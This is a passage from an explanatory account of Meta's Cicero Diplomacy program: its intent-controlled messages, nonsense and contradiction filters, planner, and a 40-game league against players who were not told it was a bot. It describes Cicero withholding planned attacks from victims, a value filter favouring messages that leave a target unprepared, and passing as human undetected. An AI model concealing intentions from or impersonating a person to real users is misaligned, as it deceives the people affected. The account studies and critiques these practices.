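| Take Norway, and move to the Barents Sea against Russia | What is the plan for Belgium? | England will move to Norway and the Barents Sea | Does Russia mind an English army in Norway? |
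| Take Norway, and support France into Belgium to keep Germany out | England can support France into Belgium | Germany could gain three units unless France blocks it. Will it block Russia? | Does Russia mind an English army in Norway? |

England asks for support into Belgium only when it plans to go there, and offers France that support only when it plans to give it. But England asks Russia the same polite question about Norway under the second and third plans, even though the second also includes a hostile move towards the Barents Sea. The question is consistent with both plans because a message can fit an intent without revealing all of it.

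Noam Brown, one of the researchers, wrote in a Reddit question session in December 2022 that Cicero always gives the language model the action it intends to take, but might withhold details from a player it is going to attack. The team posted in the session as MetaAI_Official.

Cicero could also change its plan after sending a message. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later critique, argues that its messages matched its plans too briefly to count as consistency. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compares the promises in Cicero's messages with the orders it then gave.

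Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and in a blitz game new messages often arrived faster than that. If it had started again each time, it might never have finished. The team therefore ran each of the six conversations on a separate machine, where only a new turn or a message from that conversation's player could interrupt the writing. This meant that a message to France could be slightly out of date when Cicero sent it, because it might not take account of what England had just written.

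Intents also helped determine when Cicero wrote. A separate model used human habits to predict whether to send a player another message, but it didn't receive the intent, so the researchers added a rule. If the first plan of the turn had Cicero and another player helping each other's units or attacking a common opponent, Cicero would try to send that player at least one message. After the first two in-game years, the rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

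### Did intents improve the messages?

The researchers compared three versions of the language model. The first received only the conversation, the second also received the position and recent orders, and the third, used in Cicero, received intents as well. Two expert players rated messages from each version in 126 situations, with all filters switched off.

| Inputs to the language model | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
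|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% | 7.70 |

Perplexity comes from a separate test on human messages, and a lower figure means the model gave those messages a higher probability. Intents reduced it by 0.24, three times as much as the game state did, so the intent labels evidently carried information about what people wrote.

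The first version's messages were consistent with the plan 76% of the time, even though it had no information about the plan, because many messages, such as greetings or general questions, would fit almost any plan. Counting the inconsistent messages is more useful. Adding the game state reduced them from 30 to 21, and adding intents reduced them to 9.

The difference between 21 and 9 failures is a little over two standard errors if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, so it is probably real. The last step's gains in quality and in consistency with the position are small enough to be due to chance.

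Both raters were authors of the paper, and they had picked the 126 situations for being interesting. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which version. The comparison between versions is therefore more reliable than the percentages, which might have differed with outside raters or more ordinary positions.

None of this shows that intents helped Cicero win, and neither did the researchers' tests in games between programs. Against six imitation programs, a single Cicero averaged 32.0% with intents and filters and 35.5% without them. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without them averaged 14.5%, almost exactly an even share among seven players.

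Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the imitation programs responded to how many messages they received and hardly at all to what the messages said. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, and the imitation programs had learned to cooperate with anyone who wrote a lot. A setting that made Cicero send about four times as many messages raised its score against them from 32.0% to 50.4%. Removing the filters also let more messages through, which could explain the slightly higher score without intents.

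People would presumably have cared more about the content of messages, but the team never tested Cicero on them without intent control. Emily Dinan, another of the researchers, wrote in the MetaAI_Official session that such a program would probably frustrate players and that they would quickly recognise it as an AI. That seems likely, but without that test there is no measurement of how much intent control contributed to Cicero's results in the league.

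### Filtering out nonsense

Even with intents, about one in eight of the full model's messages was inconsistent with the position. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, or about 130 per game, so at that rate errors would have come up many times in every game.

Some errors still reached players. In one game against an author of the paper, Cicero was playing Austria and asked Italy to move an army into Venice. It later wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move, and Italy pointed out that Austria had suggested it. Intent control can't prevent this kind of mistake, because each message only has to fit the plan at the time. If the plan changed between the two messages, both could have matched their intents.

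To catch nonsense, the team trained 16 classifiers to distinguish real human messages from faulty ones. They needed a large supply of faulty messages, which they produced in several ways:

- They replaced the names of countries or regions, so that an order to move to Paris might become an order to move to Picardy.
- They removed one to three messages from the conversation, so that a sensible reply no longer followed from what came before.
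- They blanked out half the words of a message and had a weaker model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. They made extra examples of this kind with numbers and negations, because the language model often miscounted units and centres.
- They had another weak model complete sentences from phrases such as "because", to imitate the language model's poor explanations.

Each classifier estimated the probability that a message was nonsense. If any of the 16 estimates passed that classifier's threshold, Cicero discarded the message.

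The researchers set the thresholds using 1,448 messages from earlier games, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. With the final settings, the filter caught 90.2% of the nonsense but flagged 63.19% of all the messages. Roughly two-thirds of the flagged messages were sensible (about 601, compared with 314 nonsensical ones). On a separate set of 362 messages, it caught 83% of the nonsense.

Rejecting a good message does little harm when the model can write another in seconds. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of messages, so Cicero wrote about two for each one that passed.

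The greater danger was that the filter would favour dull messages, since a detailed proposal for three units can be wrong in many more ways than a reply of "ok". The researchers checked for this and found that filtering shortened the median message by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters, so detailed messages mostly survived.

Simpler rules removed exact repeats, runs of very short messages, and offensive language. The team also blocked about 100 words and phrases such as "timezone" and "previous game". People often chat about such things during a game, so the language model did too, but it had no facts to base its remarks on.

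### Filtering out contradictions

A message can make perfect sense and still contradict the plan. For this, the researchers added a separate check, the intent-correspondence filter. It uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation, and asks how a new message would change the prediction for Cicero's own move. If *a* is the planned move, *D* the conversation so far and *y* the new message, the change is

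$$\Delta = P(a \mid D, y) - P(a \mid D)$$

Cicero discarded the message if Δ was below −0.005, a fall of more than half a percentage point.

Suppose Cicero plans to attack Burgundy, and the model gives that move a probability of 40%. If Cicero drafts a promise to stay out of Burgundy and the probability falls to 15%, the filter rejects the draft. A draft that says only "sounds good" might leave the probability at 40% and pass.

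The team chose the threshold using 1,013 messages from five games an early version of Cicero had played against people. Experts found that 20 of the messages contradicted the intents behind them. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected about 238 of the other 993 (24%).

As a rough estimate from these figures, filtering would leave 7 contradictory messages and about 755 others, reducing the share of sent messages that contradict the plan from 2.0% to about 0.9%. At the rate Cicero wrote in the league, that is about one contradictory message per game.

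The estimate could easily be off because it rests on only 20 contradictions. The filter's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, which would put the remaining share between 0.4% and 1.5%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same messages, which tends to make a filter look better than it is.

The rate may also be higher than average in the situations that matter most. In the 126 interesting situations, 7% of the full model's messages were inconsistent with the plan before filtering. If the filter worked equally well there, about 3.4% of the messages that passed would still be inconsistent.

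In the league games, the filter rejected 18.78% of messages. A Diplomacy expert reviewed its effect in five games between copies of Cicero. The expert thought that most of the rejected messages weren't clear contradictions, but that many were bad or "generic waffle" and the conversation was better without them. The expert also found no case where the filter blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero.

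The check covers only Cicero's own orders for the current turn. As long as a message didn't make the planned move look less likely, it could make a false statement about a third player, offer something for next year that the program would never carry out, or sound friendly while leaving out an attack. Jonathan Gray, who also worked on Cicero, said in the MetaAI_Official session that the filter removes "the most egregious cases".

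Telling other players the planned move could also reveal too much, so another filter compared messages by their likely effect on Cicero's score.

### What the planner could not control

An intent specifies the moves that a message has to fit, but not which of those moves to mention, how warm to sound or what reasons to give. The team considered but decided against richer intents that would have focused a message on particular orders, included a third player's moves, or set a tone.

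One reason was that the researchers could check a label for orders against the orders a message named, but it is much harder to label how friendly a message is or which point its writer cared about most. The planner would also have had to choose a tone and a point to emphasize. Its value function estimates scores from board positions, so it can compare two attacks but has no direct way to compare a warm message with a cold one.

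The third reason was that a more detailed intent is more likely to be unlike anything in the training data, where the language model becomes less reliable. Even simple intents had this problem to some extent. When Cicero planned to attack the recipient of a message, the language model had been trained on few messages with similar intents, because people seldom tell their victims about an attack.

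The team therefore used the top player rating and sample messages by Diplomacy experts to shape style. Before Cicero wrote its first message of a game, they inserted two of these samples into its conversation history, as though it had already sent them to other players. The language model then tended to continue in the same style, while the intent still determined which moves the message had to fit. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the one generated with the samples 73% of the time.

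Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave Cicero little control over when to ask a question, reveal information or explain its actions. It still did all three, because the people it imitated did them. According to Meta's project page, Cicero could also reassure an ally or make small talk, neither of which requires a particular order on the board.

The planner worked only with orders, positions and scores, so it was almost as narrow as a chess program. The language model could discuss nearly anything a player might bring up, but the planner could steer it only by changing the orders in the intent. Meta's researchers could usually make the messages fit the planned moves, but they had much weaker control over everything else in the messages. In its announcement, Meta describes reliably aligning language models with specific intentions as an open problem.

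## 2022: how Cicero predicted its partners and tried to influence them

Before Cicero could choose a move or propose one to another player, its planner had to estimate what the other six players would do that turn. The no-press programs made this estimate from the board alone. In full-press Diplomacy, players also tell each other what they are going to order, and much of what they say is true. A planner would miss useful information if it ignored these messages, but it would be easy to fool if it treated them all as true.

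### An anchor policy that reads messages

Cicero's anchor policy came from a language model that Bakhtin and colleagues trained to write orders instead of messages. For each turn in the records of human games, the model received the board, recent orders and one player's conversations, and learned to predict what all seven players then ordered. It did not receive the messages the other six sent one another, because a real player would not have seen them.

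The team removed likely lies from the training data for the intent model. The paper describes no such step for the anchor policy, so that policy presumably also learned how often people break their word.

Drawing moves from the model was slow, so the planner took only 30 for each player. It drew up to 1,024 more from a faster policy that ignored messages, and kept the 30 that this policy rated most likely. The faster policy had learned by self-play, so it could add good moves that people rarely make. From the combined 60 moves, the planner used the 35 with the highest anchor probability.

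### Why imitation alone is gullible

In one test position, the program plays England, and an imitation model that reads messages gives a probability of about 94% to convoying an army to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, then thanks England for agreeing to convoy it there, although England has made no agreement. After that message, the same model gives a probability of 85% to convoying the army to Belgium.

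In the human records, people seldom thank someone for an agreement that never happened, so thanks are good evidence of a deal. The thank-you message raised the model's predicted probability that England would move to Belgium from at most 6% to 85%, which multiplies the odds by about 90 or more. In effect, the model treated the message as at least about 90 times as likely in games where England was going to Belgium as in games where it was not. But the message is worthless as evidence if a player writes it to bring the move about. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that thanks and moves go together, but not that the agreement causes both.

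Meta gives a similar example, in which a player writes that they are glad the program agreed to move its unit out of Paris. A program that only imitates might then leave Paris, even if that is a bad move.

Planning helps because a message can raise a move's predicted probability without raising its expected score. piKL multiplies each move's anchor probability by a factor that grows with its expected score. Suppose England's expected final score is 17% if it chooses Norway and 14% if it chooses Belgium. After Russia's message, the anchor policy gives 85% to Belgium and at most 15% to Norway. With an anchor strength of 0.01, the three-point advantage multiplies Norway's weight relative to Belgium's by about 20, which raises Norway's probability to as much as 78%.

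A false message can still tip the choice between two moves of nearly equal value, or between moves that the value function misjudges, so Bakhtin and colleagues' claim that planning "eliminates this weakness" is too strong.

### Planning in pairs

The planner also had to account for what each player could have learned. Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, has privately discussed a move to Venice with Austria. If the planner worked out all seven players' policies together from Cicero's conversations, the simulated France would react to a plan the real France had never heard of.

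Cicero avoided this by making a separate prediction for each of the other players:

1. It calculated anchor policies for itself and one other player, using the board, recent orders and only the conversation between those two.
2. It ran DiL-piKL, the version of piKL with several anchor strengths, on the pair for 256 rounds. In each round, the faster self-play policy filled in moves for the other five players to go with whatever the pair had picked.
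3. It kept the resulting policy for the other player and started again with the next one.

The planner used six anchor strengths, ranging from 0.001 to 0.3. The researchers had it raise all six when the outcome of the turn was unusually uncertain, because they had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to small advantages in such positions. The no-press work had used higher values on the first turn, and Cicero's planner did too, multiplying them by ten.

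Cicero weighed promises as part of predicting moves, without a separate test for whether a message was a lie. If Germany promised to stay out of Burgundy, the anchor policy would normally give more weight to staying out, and the planner would then adjust for how much Germany could gain by going in. The promise would count for a lot if Germany had little to gain by breaking it, and for less as that gain grew.

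The simulated partner also had to predict Cicero. A real partner would not know how closely Cicero followed human habits, so the planner drew Cicero's anchor strength, which controlled this, at random during the calculation. In the recorded Stanford lecture *Strategic Games*, Noam Brown describes this as "a bit of theory of mind", meaning the ability to represent what others think and intend. In *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) similarly report that Cicero's approach has been described as an elementary theory of mind.

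"Elementary" is a fair description of the planner's model of a person, which consisted of a probability for each of about 35 moves. Fear, pride or a grudge could affect the prediction if they showed in the messages or recent orders, but the planner did not represent them separately.

### Deals that Cicero could not see

Predicting each player separately creates a new problem, because the other players also make deals with one another. In an example from the paper, Germany has privately agreed to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero can't tell which, but it should expect Germany's support to match France's move.

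To put such connections back, the planner drew 1,000 combinations of moves for the other six players from its separate predictions. It then gave each combination *a* the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a)}{\prod_{j} \pi_{\text{RL}}(a_j)}$$

where π<sub>RL</sub> is the self-play policy that ignores messages, and *a<sub>j</sub>* is player *j*'s part of the combination. The top of the fraction is the probability of the whole combination. The bottom is what that probability would be if the players chose independently. Combinations that usually result from a deal therefore get a weight above one.

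Suppose France's messages to Cicero suggest an 80% chance of a move to the Ruhr, while Germany has given no hint either way. Under the self-play policy, both destinations are equally likely in this position, but the move and the support match 90% of the time.

| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate predictions | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 40% | 1.8 | 72% |
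| Ruhr | Munich | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Munich | Munich | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |

Cicero now assigns a 90% probability to a supported attack, up from 50%. It also assigns a 74% probability to Germany supporting a move to the Ruhr, although only France has mentioned it.

The weights reflect the deals players usually make in similar positions. They can't show whether France and Germany have made one this turn, because the policy used to compute them has no access to any conversation.

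### Choosing Cicero's own move

With a joint prediction for the other six players, Cicero chose the move *a* that gave the highest value of

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

Here *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected final score from move *a*, and τ(*a*) is the probability that the anchor policy assigns to that move given Cicero's conversations. If Cicero has told England that it will attack Burgundy, τ is normally higher for that attack, so the second term favours moves that match what Cicero has said.

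The preference for moves that fit the conversation is small. If the conversation makes one move ten times as likely as another, the less likely move is still preferred when its expected score is more than 0.7 percentage points higher, since 0.003 × log 10 is about 0.007. In the four-survivor game described earlier, one extra centre was worth more than six points to England.

Cicero generally used higher anchor strengths to predict other players' moves than to choose its own. Messages therefore affected its predictions more than its own moves. Brown wrote in the MetaAI_Official session that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score. When every move has the same expected score, for instance when Cicero is certain to lose, the second term, which favours humanlike moves, determines its choice, and it may retaliate against whoever attacked it, as people do.

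### A truce offer and three replies

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would do better to stop. Cicero has just suggested that England concentrate on Russia while France concentrates on Italy, and the researchers try three replies from England.

| England's reply | What Cicero predicts and does |
|---|---|
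| England will leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast. |
| England refuses, because France has fought it all game and might stab it | Cicero predicts with about 90% probability that England will attack. It attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and keeps its armies on the coast. |
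| England will leave the Channel if France moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium | Cicero moves its fleet back but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving Kiel and Holland would make it too vulnerable. |

In the third case, England tries to use the truce to leave France open to attack. According to Brown's Stanford lecture, a program that relied on the imitation model alone might have made the moves England asked for. Cicero's planner compared whole sets of orders, so it could accept the useful part of the offer and reject the harmful part.

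Brown says the situation came up in a real game and inspired the example. A single position that the researchers picked can show how the planner responds to messages, but not how often it judges offers correctly.

### Choosing what to ask for

After choosing its own move, Cicero looked for a move to propose to the recipient. It considered only moves to which the planner's policy for the recipient gave at least a tenth of the probability of the recipient's most likely move. A second imitation model, which predicted the moves that people would discuss at that point in the conversation, also had to give the move at least a tenth of its own top probability. Among the moves that met both conditions, Cicero chose the one with the highest expected score for itself.

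In this invented example, Cicero is playing France and plans to attack Burgundy from Marseilles. It is about to write to England, which has armies in Belgium and London.

| England's move | Planner's probability | Imitation model's probability | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in Belgium | 55% | 45% | 12% |
| Support France into Burgundy | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Support France into Burgundy and leave London undefended | 0.5% | 1% | 28% |

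The cut-offs are 5.5% for the planner and 4.5% for the imitation model. The third move would be excellent for Cicero, but it falls below both cut-offs, and a player would probably not take the request seriously. Holding in Belgium is the most likely move but gives Cicero the lowest score. Cicero therefore asks for support into Burgundy.

The two tests screen out different kinds of bad proposal. The planner's policy is a mixture of habitual and score-seeking players, so it can give a high probability to a move that would help the recipient but that people often overlook. Cicero can then suggest a better move than the one the recipient was going to make. The imitation model limits proposals to ones a person might make, which also keeps the language model close to its training data. If no move passed both tests, Cicero used the one the imitation model rated most likely.

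A good proposal could change a partner's mind, as it did in a test game where Cicero played France and an author of the paper played Turkey. Both wanted Tunis. When Turkey refused to give it up, Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called them impossible targets. Cicero replied with fleet moves from Greece to the Ionian Sea and from there to the Tyrrhenian Sea, and Turkey wrote back, "hm, you're right". Brown points out that the plan would help Turkey advance against Austria, but would also use up the units Turkey needed to contest Tunis.

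The planner could select moves like these because they served both players, but it did not work out which argument would persuade Turkey.

Cicero also chose its move before its message, which limited what it could ask for. The planner used predictions based on the conversation so far, without first considering what its next message might change. Suppose attacking Burgundy is worthwhile only if the chance of English support is above 37.5%, as in the opening example, and the planner estimates that chance at 30%. Cicero will plan to stay at home, and its message to England will fit that plan. It therefore has no reason to request support, even if a request would have raised the chance to 50%.

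### Filtering messages by their likely effect

An intent included all of Cicero's planned orders, even attacks on the recipient, so the language model could easily reveal those attacks in its messages. Brown describes an early test in which the program, playing England, told France that it had hostile intentions and added, "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant."

The researchers therefore built the value filter, which estimated how a message would affect Cicero's score. For each recipient, the language model wrote eight candidate messages. The planner added each one to the conversation in turn, recalculated the anchor policy, and ran the pairwise planning again to predict how the recipient would move after reading it. A message's value was the score Cicero could expect from its planned move, given that prediction.

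For example, suppose Cicero plans to attack Germany, and the attack is worth 18% if Germany leaves its border open and 12% if Germany defends. If Cicero sends a message that reveals the attack, Germany defends with 80% probability, so the message has a value of 13.2%. A vague, friendly message leaves the chance of a defence at 30%, and its value is 16.2%.

The filter applied only if the highest and lowest values among the eight messages differed by at least 0.7 percentage points, or if the highest was at least 1.1 times the lowest. The second condition is much easier to meet for a player expecting a final score of 3%. The team set the thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it did, Cicero discarded the three lowest-valued messages and picked at random from the other five.

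Bakhtin and colleagues chose not to have Cicero send the highest-valued message every time, because small differences between the estimates could be meaningless. They wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much.

The estimate also assumes that messages affect the game only by changing what the recipient is expected to do. A message that promised Germany something too good to be true might raise the anchor probability of a helpful German move, but the planner would then lower the move's probability if it was bad for Germany. Such a promise should therefore score lower than it would with an imitation model alone.

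In a test on 127 situations, Diplomacy experts compared messages that the filter kept with messages it discarded. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The improvement is modest, and the test measured the experts' opinion of the messages, not whether the recipients moved as predicted.

The value filter was the part of Cicero that came closest to planning messages for their effect on another player. It favored messages that left a victim unprepared, but Cicero could only choose from a handful that the language model had written to fit its real plan.

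### A value function for players who make deals

All these calculations depended on the value function. Human records alone were a weak basis for it, because they contained only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is little evidence of the value of any one position in the middle of it.

Self-play could supply far more games, but simulating seven-way conversations in all of them would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The researchers left the conversations out and tried to preserve their effects. They trained an imitation model on the orders of all seven players together. Even without messages, this model can learn that a French move to the Ruhr tends to come with German support for that move.

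They then used this joint model as the anchor for self-play. In Diplodocus, each player had a separate anchor policy, which would have lost the connection between the two orders. For a combination *a* of all seven players' moves, the new method uses

$$p(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\sum_i \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where τ(*a*) is the human probability of the whole combination and *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*) is the expected score of player *i*'s own move. The planner can now favour better moves while still expecting players to coordinate as people do.

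With 35 candidate moves for each player, there are about 64 billion combinations, far too many to list. Training therefore used an approximation that drew samples and took one small step towards *p* at a time. As with Diplodocus, the anchor stayed fixed.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared value functions by giving each to a program that played against six coordinating imitation programs. The program averaged a score of 55% with the new value function, compared with 47% with one trained by Diplodocus's method and 45% or 46% with two trained without self-play. In a pool of programs that searched but chose their moves independently, it averaged 22% with the new value function and 26% with Diplodocus's. These results would be expected if the new value function had learned to rely on deals, because the programs in that pool made none.

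The full Cicero's average score against six imitation programs fell from 32.0% to 25.8% when its value function was trained only on human games. A single imitation program with no planner averaged 4.5% against six Ciceros, less than a third of an even share.

### How much did talking change?

A version of Cicero that read messages but sent none averaged 13.7% against the six imitation programs, less than half the full version's score. But those programs responded mostly to the number of messages they received, so this result is weak evidence of how well Cicero used its messages.

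Copies of Cicero make better opponents for this purpose. A version that neither sent nor read messages averaged 10.5% against six of them, nearly four points below an even share. But sending many more messages brought almost no benefit against them. Conversation seems to have had some value even among programs that friendly chatter didn't easily sway, although the test doesn't separate the value of sending messages from that of reading them.

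The researchers also compared Cicero's final orders in games with people with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted the times Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the supported player actually made that move.

| Source of the orders | Matching supports per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 1.6 |
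| Cicero before talking | 2.1 |
| Cicero after talking | 2.6 |
| Human players in the same games | 3.5 |

Talking increased the number by about a quarter, but Cicero still coordinated less than people did. The comparison somewhat favours the later orders, because the other players chose their moves after talking with Cicero.

### The end of the turn

Cicero's planner estimated the value of a move through the end of the game, but it considered a message's possible effects only through the end of the current turn. It never estimated how a message would affect another player's willingness to help in later turns.

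The cause is the value function, which took the board and recent orders as inputs. Suppose that in one game Cicero attacks England after promising peace, and in another it makes the same attack after openly declaring war. If the boards and orders match, the value function gives both positions the same score, even though a human England would probably be much harder to work with after the broken promise.

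Cicero could respond to lost trust once a partner showed it. If England sent an angry message after the attack, the message would change the anchor policy on the next turn, and the planner would predict less help from England. But the planner could not account for that anger when deciding whether to attack. The anchor model's input length was also limited, so the input might not include older conversations.

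Brown says Cicero always based its messages on the moves it really planned because it could not judge whether the gain on the board from a lie was worth a damaged relationship. The best players rarely lie, he says, but they sometimes do, and they have to make that judgment. A value function that took conversations as input could in principle have let Cicero make it too, but training one would have needed far more data and computing power.

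Meta's announcement claims that Cicero can work out that it will need a particular player later in the game and then "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". This seems to conflict with the Science paper, in which the researchers say that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the course of a game. Cicero may well have written friendly messages to a player whose help it later needed, because its language model had learned from people who do this. But its planner could not calculate whether being friendly would improve its chances of getting that help.

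## August to October 2022: forty games against people who were not told

Cicero played its 40 league games between 19 August and 13 October 2022, for a total of about 72 hours. Members of the online Diplomacy community designed the league, and Markus Zijlstra, who co-wrote the Science paper and knew that community well, helped organise it. Cicero played with 82 different people. Of these, 37 played only one game with it, while 18 played five or more and filled 129 of the 240 human seats.

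In the Reddit question session, edwardzachary785, Specialist-Regret241 and MetaAI_Official discussed how good the opponents were. Meta's team described them as a mixture of newcomers and experienced players who had done well in other tournaments. One opponent, who had finished ahead of Cicero twice and behind it once, agreed that skill varied widely but thought nobody in the league was among the game's best players.

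### The results

Cicero's average score was 25.8%. In its announcement, Meta emphasised that this was more than double the opponents' average of 12.4%. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's, because the seven scores in a game always total 100%. Any player who scores above 25% therefore has more than double the average of the other six. A more useful comparison is with an even share of 14.3%, which Cicero beat by 11.5 percentage points.

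Cicero's rank depends on who is included. The second row comes from counting the individual scores that Bakhtin and colleagues published.

| Group | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 | 10th |
| Played more than one game | 46 | 4th |
| Played five or more games | 19 | 2nd |
| Entered an eight-game tournament within the league | 21 | 1st |

Six of the nine people who ranked above Cicero in the full list had played only one game, and a single good game can produce a score of 49%. The other three had played two, four and eleven games. The player with eleven games averaged 35.1%, the best record of any regular player.

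The tournament win means less than it seems to, because the scoring favored people who played more games. Players could enter up to six of the eight games, and only their best three results counted. Eight games have 56 seats, so the 21 participants played fewer than three games each on average, and many of them could not drop a bad result.

The paper gives no margin of error for Cicero's league average. In the researchers' simulated games, a single result typically fell about 28 points from the average (one standard deviation), which would give a standard error of four or five points over 40 games. Cicero was therefore almost certainly better than the average player in this league. It finished nine points behind the best regular player, but that player had only eleven games, so the gap is only about one standard error and the results don't establish which of the two was stronger.

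In games with Cicero, the 18 regular players averaged 14.4%, almost exactly an even share, while the occasional players averaged 10.0%. Cicero's gain above an even share roughly equaled the occasional players' shortfall. The regulars would presumably have taken some of those points if Cicero hadn't been there, so it probably lowered their scores too.

This is a strong human level of play, but not a superhuman one. To be called superhuman, Cicero would have needed to beat leading players consistently, as DORA did in the two-player version.

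### What five-minute turns favour

The team had originally planned to play games with 24-hour turns. Writing as MetaAI_Official in the Reddit session, Emily Dinan told AnArgumentativeFool that a single such game can take months, so the team could not have played enough of them.

Short turns helped Cicero. A person with five minutes to negotiate with six other players has 50 seconds for each, including the time to study the board and enter orders. Cicero ran its six conversations on separate machines, while a seventh machine kept its orders up to date. Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *On the Diplomacy AI*, argued that the time pressure hardly affected the program and expected it to do worse against people in games with longer negotiations.

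According to Dinan, people send about as many messages in games with 24-hour turns as in blitz games, but the messages are much longer. Players also have time to question a program about its mistakes, and its answers may contain more mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's errors were harder to notice because players were short of time and because people sometimes make similar errors.

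Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, pointed out that a player who answered within five minutes at any time of day or night would also seem strange. He thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the most intense test, since players would write longer messages and still exchange them quickly.

Cicero could also send more messages than most people. In the records of human games, the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. A model that imitated the average would miss many chances to cooperate, so the researchers had Cicero try to write to every other player at the start of each turn for the first two years of the game.

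Meta also changed how Cicero timed its messages. The game records don't show when each turn began or ended, and the model trained on them often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it. In the league, Cicero therefore used the model only to decide whether to write at all. If so, it sent the message after 15 seconds, or as soon as it had finished planning and writing. This setting made Cicero send about four times as many messages in simulated games. It sent about eight per turn in the league.

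### Why the players were not told

The webDiplomacy site tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game include programs, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that their game included one. Players couldn't see one another's usernames, so even the person who played Cicero eleven times had no easy way to recognise it.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling the other players. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected a warning to make the test of its play unfair. People behave differently with programs, and in Diplomacy a player's result depends on whether others choose to cooperate. In the researchers' earlier no-press experiments, some players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. They often failed, but messages would have given them many more clues.

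The second reason is a good one if the aim is to compare Cicero's skill with a person's. But because the players weren't told, the league result applies only to games in which people don't know they are playing a program. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a comment from the day of Meta's announcement, suggests repeating the study with the players warned, and notes that they might then ally against the program.

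The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* argues that opponents could easily take advantage of Cicero if they knew how honest it was. Mowshowitz describes another weakness. People who have been betrayed may retaliate even when it hurts their own position, and the fear of this discourages others from attacking them. Cicero would often have been willing to cooperate again, because it generally did whatever it expected to raise its score. If everyone knew this, betraying it would be less risky. Cicero was partly protected from both problems as long as nobody knew which player it was.

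After the experiment, the researchers told all the participants about Cicero, offered them ways to contact the team, and asked for permission to publish their interactions with it. The players had not been given a chance to refuse to play against Cicero.

The stakes in an online board game are low, and the site's general notice gave players some warning. Not telling people that they are dealing with a bot would be harder to defend elsewhere. Bakhtin and colleagues mention laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings, to guard against manipulation. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating programs, says people should know when they are dealing with an AI and should know that it won't lie to them.

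No message during the 40 games indicated that a player thought Cicero was a program. In a chat after one game, a player mentioned that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread. This is weaker evidence that Cicero could pass as a person than success in a Turing test would be, because the judges in a Turing test know they may be talking to a machine and try to find out. Cicero's opponents weren't asked to do this, and a player who did wonder had little reason to say so during a five-minute turn.

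### Did talking help Cicero win?

Meta AI (2022) credited much of Cicero's success to its use of language, and said that people often preferred working with it to working with other people. Gratch was impressed by the program but questioned how much its dialogue had contributed compared with its planning. He pointed out that experts had rated about 10% of its messages as inconsistent with its plan or the position, although the messages they rated had not yet passed through Cicero's filters. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, which reports new games with people, also finds it unclear from the original results how much the dialogue contributed.

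The league score can't show how much persuasion contributed to Cicero's success. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% against people in the no-press tournament, where nobody could talk. The players and some of the rules were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a good planner can earn a score like Cicero's without being persuasive. In the full game, Cicero's messages may only have needed to be about as good as the human players' for it to keep the advantage it gained from its moves.

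The best evidence from the league is how often players supported one another's units. Matching supports rose from 2.1 per game before talking to 2.6 after, which closed a little over a third of the gap between Cicero and the people in the same games. The researchers also counted all support orders for other players, and the supports given or received that changed the outcome of a turn.

| Source of the orders | Supports given to others, per game | Supports that changed the outcome, per game |
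|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 7.4 | 0.98 |
| Cicero before talking | 5.8 | 1.10 |
| Cicero after talking | 6.9 | 1.48 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.72 |

Diplodocus-High gave the most support, but little of it made a difference. Cicero gave as much as people did, and its support was more often useful after it had talked to them. The improvement in the last column is about three extra supports in every eight games.

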